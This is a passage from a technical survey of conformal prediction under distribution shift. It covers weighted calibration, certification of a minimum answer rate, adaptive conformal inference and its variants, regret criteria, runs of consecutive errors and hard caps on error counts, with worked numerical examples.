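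So capping can work well on average and still leave the system with no way to recognise an unfamiliar photograph. The higher coverage target that offsets the cap enlarges the sets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. For future work, Wang and Goel instead suggest dividing the inputs into a region with nearly exact coverage and a small remainder where the method can be more cautious.

### What strict targets cost

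At the clinic's new branch, patients over 70 have a ratio of 4 and make up 40% of the total. With 100 calibration cases and an alpha of 0.1, their ratio is well below the cut-off of 11.1, so the system can act on them. If the clinic lowers alpha to 0.01, the cut-off falls to 1.01 and every patient over 70 gets a full set, even if the model diagnoses them perfectly. To avoid this, the clinic needs a total calibration weight of at least 396, or about 400 labelled cases.

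At an alpha of 0.001, 100 calibration cases are far too few. The cut-off is then 0.1, so even an input that has become five times rarer, with a weight of 0.2, gets a full set.

The error bound also counts these deferred cases, so if 40% of patients get full sets, an overall error rate of 1% allows 1.67% among everyone else. A system that deferred on every patient would meet any target. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) similarly notes that a coverage guarantee for numerical predictions is of limited use if the intervals become too wide to inform a decision.

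Some deferral is unavoidable if the model is weak. Suppose it would be wrong on 40% of inputs and the operator allows at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. Even if a perfect test could identify its wrong answers, the model could answer at most two thirds of the inputs, made up of the 60% it gets right and another 6.7% it gets wrong.

### Certifying a minimum share of answers

An operator can rule out the useless solution by demanding a minimum share of automatic answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study this double requirement under covariate shift. Their procedure considers a list of cut-offs, fixed in advance, for deciding when a model should answer. For each one, it runs two tests:

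1. It uses weighted, labelled examples from the old distribution to calculate an upper bound on the error rate among answers, with an allowance for errors in the weights.
2. It uses unlabelled examples from the new distribution to calculate a lower bound on the share of inputs that the system would answer.

If any cut-offs pass both tests, the procedure certifies the one with the highest guaranteed share of answers. Otherwise it certifies none. That outcome applies to the whole deployment, unlike deferring on a single input. The procedure assumes a known upper limit on the likelihood ratio, so its guarantee doesn't cover inputs that could never occur under the old distribution.

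Liu and colleagues prove that such a limit is not enough when the weights are unknown, because there are always situations that no valid procedure can reliably certify, even with unlimited data and a comfortable margin. Their practical version therefore assumes that inputs fall into groups, also fixed in advance, and that every input in a group has the same ratio. When they broke this assumption in a simulation, the procedure certified policies that violated the requirements, and its own tests gave no warning.

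They checked the method in 1,024 synthetic settings with at least 1,000 runs each. Given the true weights, it certified a policy in 583 settings. With estimated weights, it did so in only eight. Neither version certified a policy that broke the requirements. In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576 examples to certify every time, 64 times as many as the version with true weights. (The two versions also differed in other details, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole gap.)

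The real-data test moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, a set about news stories. A policy had to answer at least 60% of questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure was run 1,000 times each for Llama-3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it approved no policy in any of the 2,000 runs. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact approved a policy for Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an actual error rate of 27.8%.

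The refusals appear to have been correct. When the researchers later used the labels of 4,212 NewsQA questions, they estimated that Llama could have answered only 5% of questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek 20.9%. But the procedure certified eight of 1,024 synthetic settings, so it might well have refused even if the target had been feasible, and a refusal alone is weak evidence that it isn't. The later estimates are better evidence, and they suggest that more data would not have helped and that even with a 20% error limit DeepSeek could have answered only about 52.5% of the questions.

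## Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Weighting can't correct the threshold when the right answers change but the inputs look the same, as with the company's new travel policy. If the system learns the true answer after each case, it can use its own errors to adjust the threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this approach. Over a long deployment, the method brings the average error rate to alpha without assuming anything about the data.

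### The update rule

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed alpha with a working error rate, alphaₜ, that changes from case to case. For case t, the threshold is the score that a share 1 − alphaₜ of the calibration scores do not exceed. After the true answer arrives, the working rate becomes

alphaₜ₊₁ = alphaₜ + gamma(alpha − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. Gamma is the step size, a small positive number that the user picks.

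With an alpha of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.005, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0045. This raises the threshold, so later sets are larger. A success raises the working rate by 0.0005, which lowers the threshold slightly. Nine successes cancel one error, so the working rate holds steady only if the system errs on about one case in ten.

Suppose the new travel policy pushes the expenses system's error rate from its 10% target to 15%. The working rate at first falls by an average of 0.00025 per receipt (0.005 × 0.05). If lowering the working rate by one point also lowers the error rate by one point, the excess error halves about every 140 receipts and falls to one point after about 320.

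When the working rate drops below 0, the threshold is infinite and the system returns a set containing every possible outcome. When the rate rises above 1, the system returns an empty set.

### Why the average error rate approaches alpha

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the working rate always stays between −gamma and 1 + gamma. The rate moves by less than gamma at a time, so when it first drops below 0 it is still above −gamma. The next set then contains every possible outcome and can't miss, so the rate moves back up. When the rate rises above 1, the next set is empty and always misses, so the rate moves back down.

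The second step adds up all the updates from case 1 to case T. The intermediate working rates cancel, which leaves

alpha_T₊₁ − alpha₁ = gamma × (alpha × T − number of errors).

The left side can't be large, because both working rates lie in a narrow range. Dividing by gamma × T gives the bound:

|average error rate − alpha| ≤ (max(alpha₁, 1 − alpha₁) + gamma) / (gamma × T).

If the working rate starts at 0.1 and gamma is 0.005, the right side is 0.905/(0.005 × T), or 181/T. The average error rate is therefore within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within about 1.8 after 10,000.

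The large number comes from the possibility of too *few* errors, because the working rate can rise much further from 0.1 than it can fall. For too many errors, the same calculation gives (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21, so the system can make at most 21 more errors than alpha allows, which means at most 121 in the first 1,000 cases.

Neither step of the proof depends on the model, the scores or the source of the cases. The bound would hold even if an adversary who knew the current threshold picked every case. It also holds for a useless model, because the rule keeps enlarging the sets until the errors stop. The proof assumes the true answer is known after every case, but a system that defers may not always get it.

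The bounds for exchangeable data limit the chance of error in the next case, but this guarantee applies only to long-run coverage. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that a method that assumes nothing about the data could guarantee coverage at each step only by making its prediction intervals infinitely wide.

### Stock volatility and election night

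Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility, measured as the squared daily return. Each day they refitted a standard finance model to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and predicted the next day's volatility. The score was the size of the forecast error divided by the forecast, and the calibration scores came from the same five-year window. They compared the adaptive method with one that used the same forecasts and scores but kept the working rate fixed at 0.1.

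They measured local coverage over 500 trading days, or two years. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of exactly 10%, this coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. On the four stocks they plotted, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. With a fixed rate, coverage strayed far from 90%, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They picked these four stocks from 12 because the fixed rate clearly failed on them, so the plots exaggerate how often it fails. The adaptive method did well on all 12.

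At the target rate, a two-year window contains 50 errors, and local coverage is 90% whether they are spread evenly or fall within a few months.

Local coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the raw forecast error as the score, without dividing it by the forecast. Raw errors grow whenever the market becomes turbulent, so the ideal working rate moves a lot and the updates lag behind it.

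They also replayed the 2020 US election night, predicting Joe Biden's vote count in about 3,000 counties. The counties reported by time zone, from east to west. With a fixed rate, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step responds faster to change and gives a tighter bound. The table shows this when alpha is 0.1 and the working rate starts at 0.1.

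| Step size | Change after an error | Change after a success | Bound after 1,000 cases | Bound after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0009 | +0.0001 | 90 points | 9.0 points |
| 0.005 | −0.0045 | +0.0005 | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.05 | −0.045 | +0.005 | 1.9 points | 0.19 points |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 1.0 points | 0.10 points |

But a large step also makes the threshold erratic. With a step of 0.1, two errors in a row lower the working rate from 0.1 to −0.08, so at least the next eight sets are full. A system that defers on full sets would hand all eight cases to a human, however easy they were.

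Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same thing when they predicted Amazon's share price from 2006 to 2014 with a coverage target of 90%. With a step size of 0.005, coverage oscillated noticeably around the target. With a step size of 0.1, coverage was very close to the target, but the method achieved this by frequently returning infinite intervals. So neither a tight bound nor steady coverage is enough to show that a step size is good.

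The best step size, gamma, depends on how fast the environment changes. Gibbs and Candès studied a fixed model in an environment that moves at random between hidden states. Their bound on the squared gap between the actual error rate and alpha is lowest when gamma is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal working rate from one case to the next. A step of 0.005 suits an ideal rate that moves by a total of 1.25 percentage points over 1,000 cases. If the ideal rate moves 100 times as fast, the best step is 0.05. Users rarely know this speed in advance. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the working rate fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

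### Running several step sizes at once

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) removes the need to pick one step size. Its method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs several copies of the update in parallel, each with a different step size. The experiments used eight copies, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. DtACI uses a weighted average of the copies' working rates, with more weight on copies that have done well recently.

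After each outcome, DtACI scores the copies by finding the highest working rate at which the set would still have contained the true answer. A copy with a lower rate produced a larger set than necessary, and its loss is alpha times the difference between the two rates. A copy with a higher rate missed the answer, and its loss is 1 − alpha times the difference. With an alpha of 0.1, the loss for a miss is nine times the loss for an equally large difference in the other direction. This loss is called the pinball loss, and the original update is gradient descent on it. Copies with low losses gain weight. A small part of the total weight is always shared equally among the copies, so one that performed poorly in stable conditions can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

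In one simulation, the shifts were small at first, then large, then small again. AgACI, an earlier method that weights old and recent performance similarly, was slow to increase its step size when the shifts grew and never reduced it when they shrank. DtACI adapted faster. When the data did not shift, AgACI did slightly better, because DtACI can't reduce its step size to zero.

DtACI has bounds on its average loss over any stretch of a chosen length, which the experiments set to 500 cases. Its long-run guarantee is weaker than the original method's, because the average error rate is only certain to approach alpha if the two parameters that control the weights shrink towards zero. Shrinking them makes the method rely more on old data and adapt more slowly. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping them roughly constant and accepting a small bias, which made little practical difference in their examples.

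### Steps that shrink over time

A constant step causes trouble even when nothing changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, study a version that moves the threshold itself:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (errₜ − alpha).

With a constant step, a fixed model and independent cases from one distribution, the threshold provably reaches both extremes infinitely often: so low that it covers nothing, and so high that it covers everything. Chance eventually produces a run of errors long enough to push the threshold above every possible score, and a run of successes long enough to push it below every possible score. The threshold never settles, though with a small step these extremes can take a very long time to occur.

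On such data, the threshold converges to the correct value if the step shrinks at a suitable rate. The steps must sum to infinity so that the threshold can reach the correct value from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum so that random fluctuations die out. A step of 1/t^0.6 at case t meets both conditions.

With the shrinking step, the long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary data, but the bound tightens more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, a constant step of 0.05 keeps the average error rate within 0.2 percentage points of alpha after 10,000 cases, while the shrinking step guarantees only that it is within 5 percentage points.

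Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a shrinking step with a constant one on electricity demand in New South Wales and on shuffled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. At each moment, they used data they had set aside to estimate what share of outcomes the current threshold would cover. This coverage stayed close to 90% with the shrinking step and oscillated with the constant one.

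The rolling average over 1,000 cases, however, was steadier with the constant step. After a few chance errors in a row, the constant step makes the next sets far too large, which guarantees successes and pulls the average back to 90%. The shrinking step doesn't compensate for chance errors in this way, and its rolling average varied about as much as that of the best fixed threshold, which the researchers had chosen using the whole sequence. An operator who watches only a rolling average could therefore prefer the worse method.

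With a shrinking step, the threshold recovers slowly from a late change. By case 10,000 the step is 0.004, so an error barely moves the threshold. Operators can reset the step to a larger value when they suspect a shift. The average error rate still approaches alpha if resets are rare enough and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them.

### Borrowing from control engineering

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose conformal PID control, which treats the threshold like the output of a thermostat. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three corrections in a classic industrial controller.

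1. The proportional part moves the threshold up after an error and down after a success. It works on the scale of the scores, with a default step of 10% of the highest recent score, so a few errors widen the next interval without making it infinite.
2. The integral part responds to the total excess or shortfall of errors since the start. Its correction grows steeply as the total builds up and can become infinite, which forces a success.
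3. The derivative part is a second model, called a scorecaster, that predicts how high the next scores will be. It can raise the threshold before the errors arrive.

The long-run guarantee comes from the integral part and holds even if the scorecaster is poor. The first part's advantage over the original update is smaller for a robot choosing from a list of steps. A score of one minus the model's confidence can't exceed 1, so any threshold of 1 or more puts every step in the set.

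The scorecaster helped in forecasting COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a coverage target of 80%. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official US ensemble forecast missed the true number in eight of ten weeks, while conformal PID control missed it in three. The scorecaster used data from all 50 states, so it could learn from similar mistakes elsewhere, whereas most of the models in the ensemble treated each state separately. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, though the researchers report similar improvements in other states.

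A scorecaster helps only if the model's errors follow a pattern. Otherwise it adds noise and makes coverage or interval width less stable, as happened in some of the stock-price experiments. The integral part counts errors since the start, so in long deployments the total can look acceptable while recent coverage is poor. In an experiment with Google's share price, the integral part steadied coverage for most of the series, but coverage oscillated more towards the end. Counting only recent errors would be one remedy.

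### Recalculating old scores

All these methods leave the old calibration scores unchanged. If the model is retrained as data arrive, many of those scores come from earlier versions of it. They may include large errors from just after a shift, which the current model would no longer make.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recalculates the old scores whenever an outcome arrives. The method refits the model to the most recent cases, 250 in the experiments, and then calculates the error the model would have made on each case if that case had been left out of the training data. These errors replace the old scores, and the working rate changes by the usual rule. The long-run guarantee still holds because its proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

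Refitting the model 250 times for each new case would be slow. For some kinds of regression, a formula gives all the errors from a single fit by dividing each case's ordinary error by one minus that case's weight in its own prediction. The computation per case then grows with the square of the window size instead of the fourth power.

In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the first 250 of 1,000 cases. Both methods used the original update and the same type of regression, with a coverage target of 90%.

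| Calibration scores | Average coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as first calculated | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Recalculated after each case | 90.5% | 2.89 |

Recalculation made the intervals 30% narrower and removed most of the excess coverage. In a second simulation, with a nonlinear relation, the intervals were 19% narrower. Coverage also stayed nearly constant on real data about crime rates, electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, while with the other methods it dropped sharply after shifts.

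The shortcut formula only works for models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, such as kernel ridge regression, so it doesn't apply to a large language model. The user also has to fix the window size in advance, and Jun and Ohn found that this choice strongly affects the results.

### Judging methods by regret

A method can have perfect long-run coverage even if its threshold is wrong at every step. Suppose the target is 90%, and the threshold covers 80% of possible outcomes on odd days and 100% on even days. The average coverage is on target, but each day's coverage is ten points off. Gibbs and Candès credit Bastani and colleagues with the objection that the original update might reach its target only because positive and negative errors cancel.

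Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make the objection precise in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. At each step, they take the probability that the current prediction set contains the true answer, given everything so far, and measure its distance from 1 − alpha. The training-conditional regret is the expected sum of these distances. In the example, it grows by 0.1 a day, reaching 100 after 1,000 days, even though the long-run gap is zero.

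Low regret implies good long-run coverage, because the long-run coverage gap is at most the regret divided by the number of cases. Liang and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold, since a method that returns only full and empty sets can have perfect long-run coverage while its regret grows by at least alpha per case. Some earlier papers measured regret differently, by comparing a method's losses with those of the best single threshold in hindsight, which is a poor standard when the right threshold keeps changing.

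The new criterion requires a stronger assumption. The probability of coverage at a given step is only defined if the cases are random, and Liang and colleagues also assume that the cases are independent, though their distribution may change over time. Under this assumption, the method loses the protection against arbitrary sequences that made the original attractive, and it doesn't cover a robot whose actions affect what it sees next.

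Their own method, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 cases and so on. Each round uses a single threshold, calculated from the scores of the previous round. After every outcome, the method checks all stretches of the current round that end with the latest case. It divides the excess or shortfall of errors in each stretch by the square root of the stretch's length, and returns to short rounds if any result passes a cut-off. If it checked only the whole round, an early shortfall could hide a later excess.

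With N abrupt changes in T cases, the regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of (N + 1) × T, apart from logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues prove that no method based on such scores can do substantially better in the worst case. If the number of changes stays fixed, the average regret per case halves with every fourfold increase in data. But if changes keep arriving at a steady rate, N grows with T and the worst-case average regret doesn't shrink. Long-run coverage would still converge to its target, so it would be a misleading sign of success.

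In simulations with 10,000 cases, Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with constant and shrinking steps. Large constant steps reacted quickly to shifts but built up regret in calm periods. Small or shrinking steps were stable but fell behind after shifts, most clearly when the noise in the data jumped. The best step differed across settings, and DriftOCP did about as well as the best one in each.

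The simulations used a cut-off of 4, at which a jump in the error rate from 10% to 50% triggers a restart after about 100 cases. The theorem uses a much higher cut-off. If there has been no restart, the round that begins at case 1,093 has 2,187 cases and a cut-off of about 69. Even if every case in that round were an error, the statistic would only reach 42. The regret bound still holds, partly because each new round recalculates the threshold even without a restart, but the theorem doesn't cover the cut-off of 4 that produced the quick reactions in the simulations.

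Regret is also hard to observe in practice. The researchers estimated it by drawing 500 fresh cases from the true distribution at every step, but an operator sees only one outcome per case and never learns the underlying probability. Regret measures distance in both directions, so a threshold ten points too cautious adds as much regret as one ten points too lax.

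## Runs of consecutive errors under a correct long-run average

The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference limits how many errors occur, but not when they occur. If 100 of 1,000 cases are errors, a 10% target is met whether the errors come ten cases apart or all in one afternoon.

### A strategy that ignores the data

A method can meet the target error rate without a model. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a strategy that outputs full sets for the first 90% of cases and empty sets for the last 10%. Over 1,000 cases, the average error rate is exactly 10%, but the first 900 predictions are useless because they include every possible answer, and the last 100 are all errors because they include none.

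Repeatedly outputting nine full sets and then one empty set keeps the number of errors within one of its target throughout the deployment, which is a tighter guarantee than the adaptive update offers.

Bhatnagar and colleagues use regret to rule out such strategies, applying the pinball loss to thresholds instead of to working rates. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and every true answer scores 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.5 then has no loss. With an alpha of 0.1, each full set (threshold 1) has a loss of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and each empty set (threshold 0) has a loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Over 1,000 cases, the strategy's 900 full sets and 100 empty sets have a total loss of 90, and the loss keeps growing at that rate.

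But regret over the whole deployment totals 90 regardless of the order of the errors. It shows that the strategy is useless, but it is the same for 100 consecutive errors as for 100 evenly spaced ones.

### How long a run the adaptive update allows

With an alpha of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, each error lowers the working rate by 0.0045. A run of errors can continue until the rate reaches 0 and the threshold becomes infinite. If the rate starts at 0.1, it is still 0.001 after 22 errors, so the next set can miss too, and the longest possible run is 23 errors.

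A quiet period makes longer runs possible, because every nine error-free cases make room for one more error later.

| Working rate when the run starts | Error-free cases needed to get there from 0.1 | Longest run of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 112 |
| 1.0 | 1,800 | 223 |

Suppose the expenses system handles 800 routine receipts without an error. Its working rate is now 0.5, and its threshold has dropped to the median calibration score. Then the company changes its travel policy, and the model becomes confidently wrong about every new receipt. There are only two possible decisions, so a set that leaves out the right one contains only the wrong one, and the system acts on it. It can process 112 receipts wrongly before it sends one to a human.

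The run of 112 errors is barely visible in the average error rate, which is 12.3% over all 912 receipts. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) puts the limit on errors above the target at 20.9, just under the 21 that follows from the original proof. The run of 112 ends 20.8 errors above the target, and a run of 23 at the very start would end 20.7 above it. The two runs are therefore almost equally bad under a bound that counts from the first case, although one is nearly five times as long.

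These are worst-case runs. If the data distribution does not change and the cases are independent, even 23 errors in a row would practically never happen. Such runs become plausible when the relation between inputs and answers changes abruptly, which is one of the situations the update is meant to handle.

A larger step shortens the runs. With a step of 0.05, the longest run is 3 errors when the working rate starts at 0.1 and 12 when it starts at 0.5. However, at that step, just 80 error-free cases raise the working rate from 0.1 to 0.5.

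### Why the update keeps making errors

Suppose the change is so severe that every set except the full one misses the true answer. After the initial run of errors, the working rate is slightly below 0. About nine full sets bring it back above 0, and the next set misses. This cycle repeats while the conditions last, so the system errs on about one case in ten, whereas deferring every case would have avoided all errors.

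The guarantee requires these errors because it bounds the distance between the average error rate and alpha in both directions. A method that always defers therefore violates it. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies a method that outputs an empty set to force an error when another success would leave the number of errors too far below its target.

The lower limit excludes the trivial method that always outputs the full set. But an operator who cares much more about wrong actions than about deferrals has no use for a minimum number of errors.

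A simple way to limit the long runs is to cap the working rate at alpha. Successes during a quiet period then can't raise the rate any further, and with a step of 0.005 no run can exceed 23 errors. The upper half of the guarantee still holds, because the cap can only make the sets larger than the unmodified rate would at that point. The lower half no longer holds, and the system defers more than necessary when cases are easier than the calibration data. The cap also doesn't prevent the cycle of nine full sets and one error, because the working rate still climbs back from below 0.

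### Coverage within a window

Local coverage is the share of cases without error in a short window, such as the last 20 or 500 cases. A method with good local coverage in every window of 20 can't make 100 errors in a row. Good local coverage doesn't show that the sets are useful, though. A strategy that repeats nine full sets followed by one empty set has exactly 90% coverage in every window of ten.

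The original update limits errors in any window. Over a window of k cases, the number of errors exceeds alpha × k by the drop in the working rate divided by the step size, gamma. The rate can drop by at most 1 + gamma, so a step of 0.005 allows up to 201 excess errors. With a 10% target, a window of 500 cases could therefore contain 251 errors, an error rate of 50%. In a window of 10,000 cases, the rate could still reach 12%. A step of 0.05 allows at most 21 excess errors, which lowers the worst error rate in a 500-case window to about 14%.

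#### Regret in every window

Bhatnagar and colleagues instead bound the strongly adaptive regret. For each window of k cases, they compare the method's loss with that of the best fixed threshold for that window, then take the largest difference over all windows of that length. This measure does detect clustering. In the example where every true answer scores 0.5, the strategy that saves its empty sets for the end has a regret of 45 over its worst window of 100 cases, compared with 9 for the alternating strategy.

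Strongly Adaptive Online Conformal Prediction (SAOCP) starts a new copy of a threshold update rule at every case. Most copies run for only a few cases, but some run much longer. A copy that starts at case t runs for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides t, so the copy from case 64 runs 64 times as long as the one from case 65. Like DtACI, SAOCP gives more weight to copies that have performed well. But DtACI's copies all run throughout the deployment, whereas a new SAOCP copy starts from the latest combined threshold and takes large steps at first, so it can adjust quickly after a change.

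If the scores lie between 0 and D, SAOCP's regret over any k consecutive cases out of T is at most 15D × √(k(log T + 1)). This bound holds for all window lengths k at once and for any sequence of scores. The user has to know D in advance, which is easy for the robot's score of one minus confidence but not for the size of a forecasting error.

The bound is also loose. With 10,000 cases and scores between 0 and 1, it allows a regret of about 1,070 over 500 cases, but the loss from any threshold between 0 and 1 is at most 0.9 per case, or 450 in total. The bound is informative only for windows of roughly 2,800 cases or more.

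#### Low regret with an error on every case

Even a tight regret bound would not prevent a run of errors. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) describes a case where every true answer has the same score and the threshold approaches that score from above. The average regret goes to zero, but the threshold never produces an error, so coverage is 100% instead of the target 90%.

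The mirror image of their example is worse. Suppose every true answer scores 0.5 and the threshold at case t is 0.5 − 0.5/√t. The threshold is always too low, so every case is an error. But the misses shrink over time, and the regret over any window of k cases is at most 0.9 × √k, which is well within SAOCP's bound.

The pinball loss measures how far the true answer's score lies above the threshold. A near miss may be harmless for a forecast interval, but a robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave does the same damage whether the correct step's score was above the threshold by 0.001 or 0.5.

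Liu, Dobriban and Orabona show that a stricter measure, linearized regret, does imply long-run coverage. It multiplies the distance between two thresholds by the slope of the loss. The slope depends only on whether the set missed, so small misses get the same weight as large ones. But their result concerns the average over the whole deployment, so it does not restrict when the errors occur.

#### From regret to local coverage

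SAOCP and DtACI both need assumptions about how the data arise to turn a regret bound into a coverage guarantee within a window. Bhatnagar and colleagues assume that each score is random given the past and that its density is neither too high anywhere nor too low near the ideal threshold. A small regret then implies that the threshold is close to its ideal value. Under the most favorable version of these conditions, the average gap between the chance of coverage and its target shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the window's length, so halving the gap takes a window 16 times as long.

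The result also includes a term for how much the ideal threshold moves within the window. If the ideal threshold jumps only once, the result is useful for windows before or after the jump but weak for a window with the jump in the middle, because this term doesn't shrink as that window grows.

For DtACI, Gibbs and Candès bound the average squared gap between the working rate and its ideal value over a window of cases. They assume a minimum density and that the chance of coverage changes smoothly with the working rate. The bound grows with the total movement of the ideal rate in the window. The user has to choose the window length when setting DtACI's parameters, and the best settings for a window of 500 cases are not the best for 50.

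| Guarantee | What it limits | Which windows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original update, step 0.005 | Excess errors, to 201 | All lengths | Outcome known after every case |
| SAOCP, regret | Loss compared with the best fixed threshold | All lengths at once | Scores within a known range |
| SAOCP, coverage | Average gap between the chance of coverage and its target | All lengths, if the ideal threshold moves little | Random scores with suitable densities |
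| DtACI, short-term bound | Average squared gap between the working rate and its ideal | A length chosen in advance | Minimum density, and smoothness for coverage |

Only the first row limits the actual number of errors. The two coverage results are about the chance of error, so an unlucky window can still contain many more errors than expected.

#### Results in short windows

SAOCP did much better in practice than its bound implies. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on 5,111 time series, with a coverage target of 90%, 120 test cases per series and windows of 20. The table shows the results for 4,227 daily series with forecasts from Prophet, a widely used forecasting model that did poorly on these data. The last column converts the average worst coverage gap into a number of errors.

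| Method | Average coverage | Median interval width | Errors in the worst 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold from all past scores | 59.9% | 0.349 | about 14 |
| Earlier version of DtACI | 76.7% | 0.344 | about 10 |
| Same method, adjusting the threshold directly | 86.6% | 0.352 | about 6 |
| SAOCP | 86.7% | 0.349 | about 5 |

SAOCP cut the errors in the worst window by almost two thirds without making the typical interval wider. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the worst window would still contain between four and five on average, so SAOCP came close to the result expected by chance.

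The gap was much smaller with a more accurate forecasting model, at about eight errors for the ordinary threshold and seven for SAOCP. In another experiment, an image classifier's inputs switched between clean and heavily corrupted photographs every 500 cases. SAOCP's local coverage stayed closer to 90% than DtACI's, especially just after a switch.

### What it costs to hold the average close to its target

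A tighter limit on the total number of errors would also shorten the longest possible run. Gui, Barber and Ma study how much such a limit worsens performance when the data do not shift. They require the average error rate after T cases to lie within kappa × T^(−beta) of alpha, for every T and every sequence of data. Kappa is a constant, and a larger beta makes the requirement stricter. With a beta of 1, the number of errors can differ from its target only by a fixed amount, as in the original update. With a beta of 0.5, the permitted difference grows with the square root of T.

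To measure the effect of limiting the average error rate, they compare the real method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and has an error chance of exactly alpha on every case. They count the cases on which exactly one of the two methods errs. Even without the limit, a method that learns its threshold from the data must disagree with the ideal on a number of cases that grows like √T. With the limit, the lowest achievable number grows like T^max(1/2, beta). The limit therefore leaves the growth rate unchanged up to a beta of 0.5 and increases it as beta rises further.

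Random variation causes the change at 0.5. After 10,000 cases, the ideal method's error count has a standard deviation of 30. A limit well above 30 rarely matters, but a much lower one makes the method keep correcting for chance errors and successes. If the permitted band is w errors wide, random variation brings the count to an edge on about one case in w, up to a constant factor.

The table uses 10,000 cases and a kappa of 0.5. The last two columns show growth rates without their constant factors.

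| Beta | Permitted excess or shortfall of errors | Disagreements, best method | Disagreements, adaptive update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 315 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 631 | 2,512 |

A simple method achieves the best rate. It computes the ordinary conformal threshold from all past cases and overrides it only at the edges of the permitted band, using a full set at the upper edge and an empty set at the lower. When beta is below 0.5 and the data don't shift, the expected number of overrides stays bounded however long the deployment lasts.

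The adaptive update does worse because it moves the threshold after every case. With step sizes chosen to meet the same kind of limit, its disagreements grow like T^((1 + beta)/2). Gui and colleagues confirmed this ordering in 500 simulated runs of 250,000 cases each. Their comparison assumes a fixed score and unshifted data. After a real change, an ordinary threshold computed from the whole history would recover slowly, and the limit would correct only the error count.

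The limit on the error count is loose enough to allow long runs of errors. With beta and kappa both set to 0.5, the count after 10,000 cases can be anywhere from 50 below its target to 50 above it. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top takes 111 consecutive errors, which the limit allows. After a million cases, it allows a run of 1,111.

The result looks better for an operator who only wants to avoid too many errors. Gui and colleagues also consider separate exponents for the upper and lower limits, and the smaller of the two determines the rate. An operator can therefore hold excess errors to a fixed number and keep the √T rate, provided the lower limit, which demands a minimum number of errors, is loose enough.

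### A hard cap on errors

Liu studies the strictest upper limit, under which the number of errors after t cases can never exceed alpha × t, rounded down. At an alpha of 0.1, this allows no errors in the first nine cases, at most one in the first 10 and at most two in the first 20. The first nine prediction sets must therefore include every possible outcome, however good the model is.

Liu's example is a factory that predicts faults in parts and must correct every omission immediately. Its budget grows by one correction for every ten parts. The factory can save unused corrections but can't borrow future ones, so a good average at the end of the year doesn't help if the budget runs out in March.

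The system can enforce the cap on errors by outputting the set of all possible outcomes whenever one more error would exceed the cap. This works with any method and any data, as long as each outcome arrives before the next prediction.

Liu tested the guard on California house prices, using two prediction models and 5,160 test cases in random order. The adaptive update with a step of 0.005 ended each run with an error rate of about 10%, but it exceeded the cap at some point in every run, by up to 12 errors. Since the order was random, chance alone was enough to cause these violations. The guard removed all of them and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average for one model and 4.1% for the other. The share of full sets rose from 0.02% to about 1.7%, so a system that defers on full sets would defer almost 90 more cases per run.

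#### Three prices for the same cap

Liu also calculates the smallest total extra set size that the cap can cause, compared with the best method that has no cap and knows the distribution. The calculation assumes independent cases from one distribution, a finite size for the full set, and a set size that curves smoothly as the error rate moves away from alpha. The result depends on when the operator measures the extra set size.

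| When the operator measures the extra size | Growth of the lowest price | After a million cases, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| At a final case known in advance | log T | 14 |
| At the case where the expected extra size is highest | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| At the worst moment of each run, averaged over runs | √T | 1,000 |

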